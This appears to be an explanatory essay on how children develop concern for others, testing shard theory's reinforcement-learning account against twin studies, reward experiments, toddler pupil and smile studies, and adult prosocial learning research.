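A baby sees a lot of faces in her first three months, so that may be long enough to learn concern. Suppose someone spends an hour a day face to face with her and smiles at her once a minute. If we leave out the first six weeks, when she can't see well, she sees 60 smiles a day for 48 days, or about 2,900 in all.

The studies that Heyes cites suggest far more contact. In them, babies spend 65 per cent of their waking time face to face with someone, with one match a minute during that time. A baby awake for ten hours a day would therefore experience 390 matches a day.

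| Age | Smiles, at 60 a day | Matches, at 390 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,900 | 18,700 |
| 6 months | 8,300 | 53,800 |
| 12 months | 19,400 | 126,000 |

These figures are rough, and many of the matches aren't smiles. But even the lowest number would allow a lot of learning. With a learning rate of only 0.001 and a reward of 1 each time, 2,880 events would raise a weight from 0 to about 0.94. Finding concern at three months therefore doesn't prove that it is inborn.

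Most of these events would teach a baby about smiles rather than pain, which is a difficulty for shard theory. If she sees an adult in pain once a week, she sees it about 13 times in three months, and she can't help on any of those occasions. If she looks troubled because she expected a smile and didn't get one, she should have looked just as troubled when her mother read from the textbook without making eye contact. A shard theorist needs another reward that depends more closely on distress, such as relief when an unpleasant noise stops.

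Even if concern for others appeared late, that wouldn't prove that children learn it, either. Beards take more than a decade to appear, but boys don't learn to grow them. Researchers who want to know how much genes matter usually compare relatives instead of looking at when a trait appears.

### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such comparisons to criticise shard theory in 2022. He called it a "Blank Slate" theory, meaning one that gives genes only a few crude rewards and leaves everything else to experience. Behaviour geneticists have found that genes help explain differences in people's political, religious and moral values. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent, and cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 per cent.

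He added that many traits become more heritable as children grow up. He thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because it says that genes set up the reward system before birth and experience drives development after that.

Miller also objected that Turner's argument about the location of concepts would rule out things that genes do. Genes have no more access to a finished heart or spine than to a finished concept, but they still build hearts and spines. Another participant replied that some things develop in a much more complicated way than others. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but wanting dollar bills depends on what people learn. Turner accepted that evolution could favour a tendency to care more about one's own group. He denied only that genes can wire a circuit to one particular idea, such as death.

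### What twins show

Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population and under particular conditions, that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins reflects the other half of the genetic effect. Doubling it gives a rough estimate:

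heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' scores match perfectly, and 0 that twins are no more alike than strangers.

Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues studied 409 pairs of twins in Colorado for *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (2008). Mothers and examiners pretended to hurt themselves in front of one twin at a time, at home and in a laboratory. Coders rated each child's concern and attempts to understand the injury, such as looking from a finger to the person's face or asking "Owie?". The table gives the average twin correlations for these ratings, then the estimated shares of variation in an overall empathy score due to genes and environment, which come from a more detailed model.

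| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Nonshared environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 20 months | 0.30 | 0.33 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| 24 months | 0.35 | 0.22 | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| 36 months | 0.33 | 0.19 | 25% | 9% | 66% |

Shared environment covers whatever makes twins alike apart from their genes, such as their parents' warmth. Nonshared environment covers whatever makes them differ, such as having different friends, and its column also includes measurement error. At 24 months, the simple formula gives 2 × (0.35 − 0.22) = 26 per cent, close to the model's 24 per cent.

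The estimates are uncertain. When Knafo and colleagues looked only at what the four measures of empathy had in common, genes explained 34 per cent of the differences at 24 months, but the margin of error ran from 0 to 74 per cent. The large share attributed to the home at 14 months may also be too high, because the same mother acted for both twins, and good acting would raise both children's scores.

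Even so, the pattern fits Miller's claim that heritability rises with age. At 14 months, however, the differences between children came entirely from experience and measurement error, the opposite of what one might expect if inborn differences in sympathy were visible from the start.

### Genes that change how a child learns

Turner replied to the evidence on heritability that genes can affect what people learn without encoding what is learned. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, but he doubts that genes encode any mathematics. They may instead affect how neurons first connect, or how well learning works in the brain areas that people end up using for mathematics. Genes might likewise make a smile more rewarding for one child than for another.

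We can use the delta rule to see what this would do to heritability. Suppose three children have the same experiences and start with no concern for others. Anna gets a reward of 1 each time and has a learning rate of 0.1. Ben's genes make the reward only 0.6, while Cara's genes halve her learning rate to 0.05.

| Rewarded occasions | Anna | Ben (weaker reward) | Cara (slower learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
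| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The children start out the same, so at first genes explain none of the differences between them. The gap between Anna and Ben then grows and persists, although none of their genes encode anything about other people. Miller was therefore wrong to think that shard theory requires heritability to fall with age. Cara falls behind and then catches up, so if genes mostly affected how fast children learn, heritability should rise and later fall. Researchers could look for these patterns by following twins for longer.

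The twin study doesn't fit this calculation perfectly, because Knafo and colleagues found no overall genetic effect at 14 months. By that age, children have seen tens of thousands of smiles, so Anna and Ben should already differ greatly. A shard theorist could say that only the occasions when children help someone matter, and these are rare until the second year.

### What heritability can settle

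Miller's evidence refutes the view that differences in people's values come only from upbringing, but it can't show that genes encode those values, because behaviour that is clearly learned can be heritable too. For example, whether people vote is partly heritable.

Low heritability wouldn't show that people learn to care, either. Nearly everyone has ten fingers because of their genes, but the differences between people mostly come from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. If every baby had Byrnes's circuit in much the same form, genes would explain few of the differences in concern even though the circuit was inborn. Genes could also affect how much the value a child places on its own experience extends to other people's. So all three accounts are compatible with any heritability from low to fairly high.

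Heritability estimates also can't separate the effects of parents' genes from those of the home when the same parents provide both. Studies of adopted children, including one on callousness, can separate them better because the biological parents provide the genes and the adoptive parents provide the upbringing.

Knafo and colleagues also found that experiences the twins didn't share, together with measurement error, explained at least half of the differences in empathy at every age, but they found no sign that these effects carried over from one age to the next. This bears more directly on shard theory. Even in the same home, one twin may get a delighted response when she offers a toy to a crying child, while her brother gets pushed away. If rewards build lasting concern, such differences should accumulate, and the twin who is rewarded more should stay ahead.

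Some of this is to be expected, because measurement errors don't carry over, and a few short scenes may be too crude to detect small, lasting effects. The effects of the shared environment at 14 months did carry over, though they weakened with time. But if each child's own rewards shape how much she cares, some of their effect should remain a year later. Researchers could test this directly by recording how people respond to each twin's early attempts at kindness and checking whether the twin who got warmer responses shows more concern at three.

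## Whether praise and reward build helping or undermine it

Most early kindness that researchers can record is simple help, such as picking up something an adult has dropped. Parents can teach this with praise only if they start praising early enough. The psychologist Audun Dahl (2012) telephoned 76 mothers of infants aged 11 to 24 months and asked each to describe a recent time her child had helped. He found that parents already encourage and praise help around a child's first birthday. He also filmed infants in middle-class American families for *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples* (2015).

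Parents seem to praise young children for helping even when the help isn't useful. *Happily Unhelpful* asked parents why their young children help, and praise was one of the most common answers, along with fun and the pleasure of company. The mother of a 23-month-old boy said that his help was usually no use, but that she praised him for it anyway while correcting him.

### Encouragement and play

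One-year-olds who get more encouragement and praise for helping are more ready to help their parents later, according to *Better Language — Faster Helper*. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reports the same link, both at the time of the praise and later. But the helping may instead cause the praise, since a helpful child gives her parents more to praise.

Dahl and his colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment published in 2017. An experimenter encouraged and praised a randomly chosen half of the infants for helping and did neither for the other half. According to the grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, theories that trace helping to adults' guidance implied that more encouragement would produce more helpful infants, while the theory that infants have a natural tendency to help did not. The encouragement and praise did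 increase helping, but only in infants younger than about 15 months. This result partly supports the guidance theories, but it doesn't show whether the praise or the encouragement was responsible, because the infants got both together. The praise may have rewarded them, or the infants may simply have learned from the encouragement what the adult wanted.

Playing with a child can make the child much more likely to help, even if nobody mentions helping. In *Rethinking natural altruism* (2014), Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck had an adult either play with a one- or two-year-old, passing a toy back and forth, or play in a friendly way alongside the child. The adult then needed help picking things up. According to UCLA's *Stanford psychologists show that altruism is not simply innate* (2014), the children who had played with the adult were three times as likely to help as the others. In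 a similar experiment with older children, those who had played with the adult were twice as likely to help.

Reward can't have strengthened helping here, because nobody had helped yet when the play took place. In *Reciprocal play fuels the social construction of early altruism* (2016), Cortes Barragan argues that such play leads children to expect kindness from the other person, and that they help more when they expect it. He distinguishes this immediate effect from the possibility that years of play with parents build altruism in the first place. Several of his later studies suggest that children help more if their parents play with them in this way. The brief experiment supports only the immediate effect, and even that may have little to do with reciprocity, since an adult who shares a toy is also more fun than one who plays alone.

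Still, the result affects how we interpret other experiments. In most of them, a researcher first gets the infant used to handing objects back and forth, and *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* notes that infants help far less without this preparation. The help described as spontaneous therefore comes from a child who has just learned that the adult is a good playmate.

A return favour isn't necessary, however. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, an adult begged for pieces of fruit and kept whatever he got. Of the 23 infants who gave him any, ten gave him every piece.

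### When a toy reduces helping

The best-known evidence against reinforcement comes from a 2008 experiment with 36 German children of about 20 months, which Warneken and Tomasello reported in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*. A woman at a desk dropped things such as a pen and reached for them without success. When a child helped, she responded in one of three ways. She gave some children a cube that they could drop into a machine to make a jingling sound, and she thanked and praised others. With the rest, she took the object and carried on without a word.

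Once a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The woman kept dropping things, but to help her the children now had to leave a toy instrument that lit up and played tunes. Children who had received no response helped 89 per cent of the time, those who had received praise 81 per cent, and those who had received cubes only 53 per cent.

The difference of 36 percentage points between the cube and no-response groups is large, but each group had only 12 children. The margin of error, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 13 to 59 points. The study also left out 18 children who wouldn't leave their parent or didn't help often enough, so the result applies to toddlers already keen to help. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might benefit children who aren't.

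Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. The standard explanation is that people rewarded for something they enjoy come to think they are doing it for the reward, and lose interest when the reward stops. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett first showed the effect in children in 1973. Children who drew pictures for a promised reward later drew less, whereas those who got the reward as a surprise drew as much as those who got none. Fabes and colleagues found in 1989 that rewards also reduced later helping in children aged 6 to 12.

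Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested a kind of helping that required children to give up more. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release four marbles, three for the child and one for the puppet. Most children would give the puppet a marble to make the shares equal. During the first few rounds, one group got a small gift for doing so, such as a balloon or a rubber bracelet, while the other groups got praise or an ordinary response.

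When the gifts stopped, the children who had received them shared fewer marbles. They were also less willing to share in two situations where nobody had offered a gift. In one, an adult handed out dice unequally, and none of the children in the gift group shared them. In the other, each child had six stickers and could give some to the puppet. Five of the 16 children in the gift group gave none, compared with one in the other two groups combined.

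These children may just have been annoyed with the puppet, which had a box full of gifts and refused to hand out any more. So in a second study with another 48 children, an adult gave the gifts and then left the room. The treatment now accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in sharing marbles, down from 24 per cent, and the difference between groups fell just short of statistical significance. The effect on dice appeared again. The gift group gave as many stickers as the others, though the puppet had to ask more insistently.

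Rewards do not always reduce helping. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when they knew they would get a reward. The paper suggests that rewards do harm only when children help first and get the reward straight afterwards, because they then conclude that they helped for the reward. Guttmann's children knew about the reward beforehand, but the children in the other experiments did too. The woman in the 2008 experiment showed the child the cube while she was reaching for her pen, and Ulber and colleagues promised their gifts in advance. A better explanation is that Guttmann's children still had something to gain, since a promised toy can increase helping while it is on offer and reduce it once the toys run out.

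In a student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata (2024) tried to replicate the 2008 experiment with four-year-olds. None of the children who had received rewards stopped helping, and Zapata counts this as agreement with the original. That is too generous, because only two of the original 36 children stopped completely. The original finding was that children who had received cubes helped less often, and a replication has to show the same drop.

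None of these experiments tested whether the effect lasted. Ulber's session took about 25 minutes, and a child who is less generous after losing a supply of balloons may be back to normal by the next morning.

### Which computation gets the credit

These findings seem to refute any account in which reward builds helping, because the children received cubes as a reward right after they helped, and then helped less.

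A shard theorist could reply that the cubes strengthened whatever the children were thinking about when they helped, not helping as such. A child who picks up the pen while thinking about the cube learns to help in order to get cubes, which gives her no reason to help when there are none. If she is thinking about the woman's difficulty instead, and then sees the woman's relief, she learns to help in order to relieve the woman. Warneken and Tomasello similarly end their paper by suggesting that children offered a reward may come to see helping as only a means to something better.

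The delta rule shows the extent to which this reply holds. Suppose a girl's plans have two features, "help her" and "get a cube". "Help her" has a weight of 0.5, because seeing the woman get her pen back is worth 0.5 to the girl. The girl tried the jingling machine before the experiment and loved it, so "get a cube" has a weight of 1. The learning rate is 0.1. The table shows the weight of "help her" after the girl has helped five times.

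| What happens when she helps | Weight of "help her" afterwards |
|---|---|
| She gets no cube and sees the woman's relief | 0.50 |
| She sees the relief and gets a cube she wasn't thinking about | 0.91 |
| She expects the cube, gets it and sees the relief | 0.50 |
| She expects the cube, gets it and doesn't notice the relief | 0.33 |

If the girl expects the cube, the cube's feature already predicts the extra reward, so the weight on "help her" does not rise. This explains why toys might fail to build helping, but not why they reduced it in the experiments. Only the last row shows a reduction. In that case, the girl is so interested in the cube that she misses the woman's relief. She expected a reward of 1.5 and got only 1, so both weights fall.

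The reply therefore also depends on the assumption that toys distract children from the person they are helping. This is plausible, and researchers could check it on video by measuring where children look after they hand over the pen. It would also explain why the effect of gifts spread from marbles to dice, because a child who has come to care less about the puppet should care less in both situations.

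The second row fits the evidence less well. A surprise reward should strengthen helping, but in the 1973 experiment surprise rewards left children's interest in drawing unchanged. However, one reward would raise the weight only from 0.5 to 0.6, and an experiment could easily miss a change that small.

Ulber and colleagues found no decline in helping from one trial to the next in either study, though each test had only three trials. This is some evidence against a simpler explanation, that the girl helps less because she is disappointed. If she still expected cubes after they had stopped, each act of help would bring a negative error and "help her" would lose weight. She would then start out as helpful as the other children and become less helpful over the trials.

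Shard theory did not predict this result, since Pope and Turner published their essays 14 years after the study. Warneken and Tomasello drew on the theory of overjustification, and expected toys to reduce helping and praise to leave it unchanged or increase it. The idea that credit goes to particular computations can explain the result, but with different assumptions about what the child expects and notices, it could also have explained an increase in helping or no change.

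Children may also draw conclusions about themselves. Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) let preschoolers choose whether to share something. When sharing meant giving up something they wanted, children later shared more with someone new. Chernyak and Kushnir think that children who freely make a hard choice infer that they are the kind of person who shares. On a simple reinforcement account, giving something up should have made sharing less rewarding and so less likely. A shard theorist would have to say that a hard choice makes a child think more about the other person, which strengthens those thoughts.

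### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The two explanations of the cube experiment lead to different predictions. If the toy reduces children's interest in helping by distracting them from the woman's relief, making her relief obvious should preserve that interest. If the toy does so by giving them a new reason to help, making her relief obvious should make little difference.

Researchers could test this with four groups of toddlers. The woman promises a cube to two groups and offers nothing to the other two. In one group of each pair, she visibly relaxes when she gets her pen, goes back to writing, and waits a few seconds before handing over any cube. In the other, she turns away at once, so the child can't see her face or what she does with the pen. Later, all the children get a chance to help a different adult who offers no cubes.

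| Group | Later helping if relief is what counts | Later helping if the toy replaces the motive |
|---|---|---|
| No cube, relief visible | High | High |
| No cube, relief hidden | Low | High |
| Cube, relief visible | High | Low |
| Cube, relief hidden | Low | Low |

If the true effect is half as large as the one in the 2008 experiment, each group would need about 40 children for a good chance of detecting it. The researchers should also repeat the test a week later.

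A fifth group could get cubes they never expect, perhaps from someone else who comes in afterwards. The delta rule predicts that these children would be the most helpful, while overjustification theory predicts that they would help about as much as children who got no cubes.

### Explanation, imitation and norms

Children can also learn to help without being rewarded, when their parents explain why someone needs help, insist that they help, or help others themselves while the children watch.

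The evidence on explanation is mixed. Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, studied 273 infants and their mothers in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the north of England. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother had three minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box. Coders rated from 0 to 3 how insistent she was and, separately, how much she asked, pleaded and gave reasons. When the infants were 16 and 22 months old, an experimenter dropped cups and a bottle in front of them and did not thank them for helping to pick these up.

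Infants with more insistent mothers helped more at all three sites, and they helped the experimenter as well as their mothers. Each extra point for insistence was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of helping the experimenter. Pleading and giving reasons made no detectable difference among the English families, but almost all the English mothers did this, so there was little variation to study. The new study did not replicate an earlier finding by Köster and colleagues that explanation predicted spontaneous helping in urban Germany and insistence predicted it in rural Brazil. The new study was also correlational, and mothers may insist more when they know their child will respond.

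Mothers' expectations may matter more than the techniques they use to encourage helping. *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall, Holden and colleagues, 2025) compared families in rural Uganda with families in and around York. The English mothers reported using more ways to get their children to help, such as asking, demonstrating and rewarding. Yet over 85 per cent of the Ugandan mothers expected an 18-month-old to help, compared with 35 per cent of the English mothers, and the Ugandan infants helped more often and more quickly. This fits poorly with the idea that helping grows in proportion to praise. Children who take part in household work all day may not need much praise, because they can see that the work matters to everyone.

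Parents also give toddlers concrete instructions. In *Early socialization of prosocial behavior*, Waugh, Brownell and Pollock (2015) watched 46 parents do a household chore with a child of 18 or 24 months, and the parents commonly asked for the specific actions it required. These requests teach a child what helping consists of, which she has to know before a reward for it can be useful.

Imitation seems to have narrow effects at first. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that 16-month-olds who watch someone help become more helpful only at the same task, and that their past dealings with the person in need also matter. Older children may pick up something more general. In *Caregiver Simpatía Predicts Latino Children's Prosocial Behavior*, Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026) tested 100 children aged four to seven in a park in Los Angeles County. Caregivers filled in a questionnaire about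 *simpatía*, a Latino ideal of warmth and social harmony, and the children played a sticker game that measured generosity towards a stranger. Children whose caregivers valued *simpatía* more were more generous, even after allowing for age, family hardship and other differences.

Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff think that children copy how they see their caregivers treat people. However, they measured caregivers' stated values rather than their behaviour, and 93 per cent of the caregivers were the children's mothers or fathers, who also passed on their genes.

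Norms can lead people to help a lot while feeling very little concern for those they help. Jensen and colleagues point out that children may help because adults have taught them to, just as they learn to eat with a fork. A boy who gives up his seat on the bus because it is the custom is behaving prosocially, but he may not be thinking about the old man who takes it. Praise can also teach a norm, since telling a child that she is a helpful person gives her a standard to live up to as well as pleasing her. In a 1980 study by Grusec and Redler, children aged five to eight gave more of their winnings to poor children if an adult had earlier praised either their generosity or their helpful personality.

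### Natural altruism or gradual growth

Warneken and Tomasello hold that children are altruistic by nature. In *The roots of human altruism* (2008), they argue that infants of 14 to 18 months help without any reward, and very probably without thinking about their reputation or favours in return. In their view, parents influence this tendency but don't create it, and social experience shapes it as children deal with more people in more situations.

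Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, think altruism develops in four phases between infancy and preschool age. Infants hand over objects because they like doing things with people, and children only later feel they ought to help. One-year-olds in helping experiments often start playing instead, and show no sign of feeling they have neglected a duty.

Both sides agree that social experience matters by the age of three or four, but they disagree about whether children are already trying to benefit the other person when they first start to help.

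Warneken and Tomasello argued that 14-month-olds have had very few opportunities to get rewards for helping. Dahl's interviews weaken this argument because they suggest that praise begins around the first birthday, and two months of praise could be enough to teach a child to hand over a spoon.

Their argument from toddlers who help without an audience is better, though it concerns slightly older children. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarises experiments in which toddlers helped whether or not anyone was watching, encouraging or thanking them. In one, described by Warneken (2015), cans rolled off a table without their owner noticing. Children from the age of two reliably brought the cans back, but didn't do so in similar scenes where nobody needed help. The owner hadn't reached for the cans or given the children a pleading look, so they must have worked out for themselves that the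 owner would want them.

Younger children seem to rely much more on such signals. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that 18-month-olds helped regardless of how much the other person needed it, while preschoolers favoured the needier person. It also describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds handed over only the object someone was reaching for at that moment, while 24-month-olds could use what the person had reached for earlier. These findings fit Dahl and Paulus's account better than the view that concern for others is complete from the start. But they don't settle what infants want, because an infant might want to help but be bad at telling who needs it.

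The cube experiment also can't show whether the motive to help is inborn or learned. Warneken and Tomasello take it as evidence that toddlers help for its own sake, which seems right for most of the children they tested, but an intrinsic motive can be learned. The baby in Pope and Turner's example learns to want juice for its own sake. Ulber and colleagues say they can't tell whether three-year-olds were born wanting to share fairly or learned it and made it their own. The experiments refute the old view that small children help only to get things from adults, but shard theorists don't hold that view.

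Reinforcement accounts have to explain the children in the 2008 experiment who got neither a cube nor thanks. These children helped five times in the first part and then about eight times out of nine in the second. If those 13 acts of help had brought no reward, a weight of 0.5 would have fallen to about 0.13 at a learning rate of 0.1, and the children should have gone to play with the toy trumpet instead. Either they learn much more slowly than that, or seeing the woman get her pen back and carry on writing was rewarding.

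## Whether another person's good acts as a reward

The toddlers who kept helping without a toy or a word of thanks may have found it rewarding to see the woman get her pen back. All three accounts need a reward that rises and falls with how other people are doing, though they differ on where it comes from. Psychologists have looked for signs of it in toddlers' eyes and faces and in adults' brains. They have also studied children who seem to care unusually little about others, whether because of their genes or because of where they spent their first years.

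### Does it matter who helps?

In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils to find out whether the children want to do the helping themselves or just want the person to be helped. Pupils widen when people are alert or upset, and toddlers can't widen them deliberately. The children saw an adult who needed help, then either helped the adult themselves, watched somebody else help, or saw the adult get no help. Their pupils were about the same size whoever had helped, and larger when nobody did.

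The dropped peg case needed a test like this, and the result suggests that the children cared whether the adult got help, not who got the credit.

The children might only have wanted to see an interrupted action finished. *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) tested this by having children watch one adult respond to another's need in the wrong way. According to *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, the helper fetched the wrong object, and the children's pupils widened. Their pupils didn't widen when there was no helper and an object flew to the adult by itself. In another experiment in the 2016 paper, the children whose pupils had widened more were quicker to help.

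These results favour sympathy reward over approval reward, because a child who only watches has done nothing that anyone could approve of. They don't show that the reward is inborn, since a two-year-old could have learned that contented people look after her better.

Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, question whether toddlers' pupil size reflects concern at all, and suggest that toddlers may want to interact with people and join in with what they are doing. That doesn't easily explain why children settled when a third person helped, since they had just lost their chance to join in. According to *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, critics also think that the children may want to comply with a direct request. This explains the result better, because an adult who reaches for something is asking for it, and once anyone has handed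 it over, no request is left. Researchers could remove the request by recording toddlers' pupils in the scene where cans roll off a table without their owner noticing.

Pupil size also shows how aroused a child is, but not whether the feeling is good or bad, and a reward has to be one or the other. If the children were upset that nobody was helping, help would bring relief, but if they were only curious, it would just end an interesting scene.

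### Smiles after giving

Facial expressions show more clearly whether a feeling is pleasant. Aknin, Hamlin and Dunn (2012), in *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children*, filmed 20 toddlers who were nearly two. Each child met a monkey puppet that liked treats and then got eight crackers of her own. She then watched the experimenter give the monkey a cracker, gave it a cracker the experimenter had found, and gave it one of her own, in varying order. The monkey made the same delighted eating noises each time. The children looked happier when they gave crackers than when they received them, and happier giving away their own cracker than a found one.

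Aknin and colleagues argued that upbringing couldn't easily explain this last difference, because parents are unlikely to praise a gift more when it costs the child something. They concluded that people have evolved to find giving rewarding. Economists call this rewarding feeling the "warm glow".

Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, repeated the experiment with 134 toddlers aged 16 to 24 months. Two of the original researchers took part. The children in the first study might simply have enjoyed doing what an adult asked, so Tan's team added a scene in which the experimenter asked the children to give themselves a cracker. Coders who saw only the children's faces rated each child's happiness from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 5 is a small smile.

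| What happened | Average happiness |
|---|---|
| Child gave the monkey a found cracker | 5.16 |
| Child gave the monkey one of her own | 5.07 |
| Child watched the experimenter give the monkey one | 4.94 |
| Child received eight crackers | 4.32 |
| Child gave herself a found cracker | 4.21 |

Obedience can't explain these numbers, because children who obediently fed themselves looked no happier than neutral. However, the children were no happier giving away their own cracker than a found one, which removes the main evidence for the argument about upbringing.

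Most of the child's pleasure also didn't depend on doing anything. Giving the monkey a found cracker raised happiness by 0.84 compared with receiving crackers, and watching somebody else give it one raised happiness by 0.62, about three-quarters as much. This agrees with the pupil studies.

This finding fits spillover less well. If the monkey's cracker seems good to the child only because it resembles her own, she should value it less than her own, just as the brother's hug was worth half as much as the girl's. But the children looked happier when the monkey ate than when they got crackers themselves. A defender of spillover could reply that smiles are a poor measure of how much a child enjoys food, since a toddler with eight crackers is probably paying attention to them.

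A bigger problem is that the children may have been smiling at the puppet's act. In all three of the scenes that made them smile, a monkey puppet pushed its nose into a bowl and said "yum, yum, yum", which many toddlers would find funny. Tan and colleagues checked whether children smiled more when the monkey seemed more enthusiastic, and found no link. But the enthusiasm ratings hardly varied, with 92.5 per cent falling between 5 and 6, and the researchers accept that the monkey's happiness could still affect the child's. A better check would have the monkey perform the same routine over an empty bowl.

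The 2012 paper includes a rougher comparison of this kind. Eleven toddlers shared a toy with a puppet, and twelve others pressed a noisy toy that a puppet had taught them to use. The puppets responded cheerfully in both cases, but the toddlers who shared looked happier. But those toddlers were also two months older, and the two groups came from separate studies with different games.

Praise doesn't seem to explain why helping is pleasant. Song, Broekhuizen and Dubas (2020), in *Happy Little Benefactor*, studied Dutch and Chinese children and found that toddlers looked happier after helping an adult than when they first met her, but didn't look any happier after she thanked them. This is hard to explain with approval reward, unless the toddlers already expected her to be pleased.

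Tan and colleagues add that older toddlers took no more pleasure in giving than younger ones, and take this as a sign that the pleasure doesn't come only from upbringing. But parents start praising help around a child's first birthday, so the pleasure could have grown and levelled off before 16 months. Neither experiment tested whether the children who smiled most went on to give most, as they should if the pleasure acts as a reward.

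### Learning on a stranger's behalf

Experiments with adults can test whether a benefit to someone else drives learning as the delta rule describes. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, 2016), people in a brain scanner repeatedly chose between symbols that each had some chance of producing a reward. The rewards went to the participant in some rounds, to another person in others, and to nobody in the rest.

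Models of this kind give each symbol a value V, which changes after every choice:

new V = V + α × (r − V)

This is the delta rule with a single feature. The reward r is 1 if the symbol pays and 0 if it doesn't, whoever gets the money, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α can differ depending on who benefits. A second equation turns the values of the two symbols, A and B, into a choice:

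chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (A − B)))

A person with a high β nearly always picks the symbol with the higher value, and a person with a β of 0 chooses at random. Researchers look for the α and β that best fit each person's choices.

Suppose choosing a symbol brings a reward three times out of four, and a woman has a learning rate of 0.3 when she plays for herself and 0.15 when she plays for a stranger. After she has chosen the symbol five times, the value she has learned for it will average 0.62 if she is playing for herself and 0.42 if she is playing for the stranger. After ten choices, the averages are 0.73 and 0.60. Both approach 0.75, so she will eventually do equally well for the stranger.

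Lockwood and colleagues found that people learned to win rewards for someone else, though more slowly than for themselves. Activity in part of the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors only when another person stood to benefit. People who scored higher on empathy learned faster for the other person, and their brain response was more specific to that person. If people had simply enjoyed guessing correctly, the same signal should also have appeared in rounds in which nobody benefited.

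The slower learning has two possible explanations. People may update more slowly when a stranger benefits, like Cara, who learned slowly but caught up. Or they may value the stranger's reward less, so that r is really 0.5 instead of 1, like Ben, whose weaker reward left him permanently behind. A long enough experiment could distinguish the two. Suppose one symbol gives a reward three times out of four, the other gives one once in four, and β is 4. Someone who learns slowly will eventually choose the better symbol for the stranger 88 per cent of the time, just as they would for themselves. Someone who values the stranger's reward half as much as their own will never get above 73 per cent on average.

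The selfish bias may also apply mostly to money. People are particularly good at learning which choices spare another person physical harm.

Research on adolescents complicates the link with empathy. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, participants who were better at understanding other people's feelings made better choices for others but had lower learning rates. A high learning rate therefore isn't a measure of how much someone cares, because learning slowly can be an advantage when even a good symbol sometimes gives no reward. If a symbol with a value of 0.75 gives no reward once, a learning rate of 0.5 cuts its value to about 0.38, and the person may abandon it. A learning rate of 0.1 cuts it only to about 0.68.

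People can also learn how much to care by watching others. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that adults' empathy for someone in pain changed after they watched people who showed either a lot of empathy or very little. Activity in brain regions that respond to other people's pain also changed, which makes it less likely that the participants only adjusted their answers to fit in. None of the three accounts gives this kind of imitation much of a role.

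None of these can show how care first forms, and neither can Zhang and Hackel's experiments on pairing. The model assumes that a stranger's gain counts as a reward, but an adult's past experience could have made it one. A brain region that responds specifically to other people's rewards could also have become specialized through experience, just as a patch of cortex comes to respond specifically to written words when people learn to read.

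### When distress fails to punish

If the reward for other people's good is real, children in whom it is weak should grow up caring less. James Blair, a psychologist who studies psychopathy, proposed a theory along these lines in the 1990s. He started from the observation that many animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, as when a dog rolls over and exposes its throat. Blair suggested that humans have a similar mechanism, which reacts to a sad or frightened face or to crying. The reaction is unpleasant and interrupts whatever the person is doing. Since a child's harmful acts often make someone cry, the acts become unpleasant, and eventually so does the thought of them. Blair argued that in people with psychopathy, the reaction is too weak for this to happen.

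The reaction works like the sympathy penalty that stopped the boy from taking coins from his mother's purse, except that the sight or sound of distress triggers it. Suppose a boy with a weak reaction snatches toys from other children. Each toy is worth 1 to him, and the other child's crying subtracts only 0.3. The weight of snatching settles at +0.7, so he keeps snatching whenever no adult is watching.

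Blair's mechanism resembles Pope and Turner's smile detector with the sign reversed. It responds to faces and sounds, so it doesn't need to find a learned concept in the cortex. It would also give shard theorists a reward tied closely to distress, which they lacked when explaining why three-month-olds look troubled by another person's pain. But it better explains why people avoid hurting others than why they help them. The boy can escape the sound of crying by leaving the room, and nothing in the mechanism makes him want anyone to be happy.

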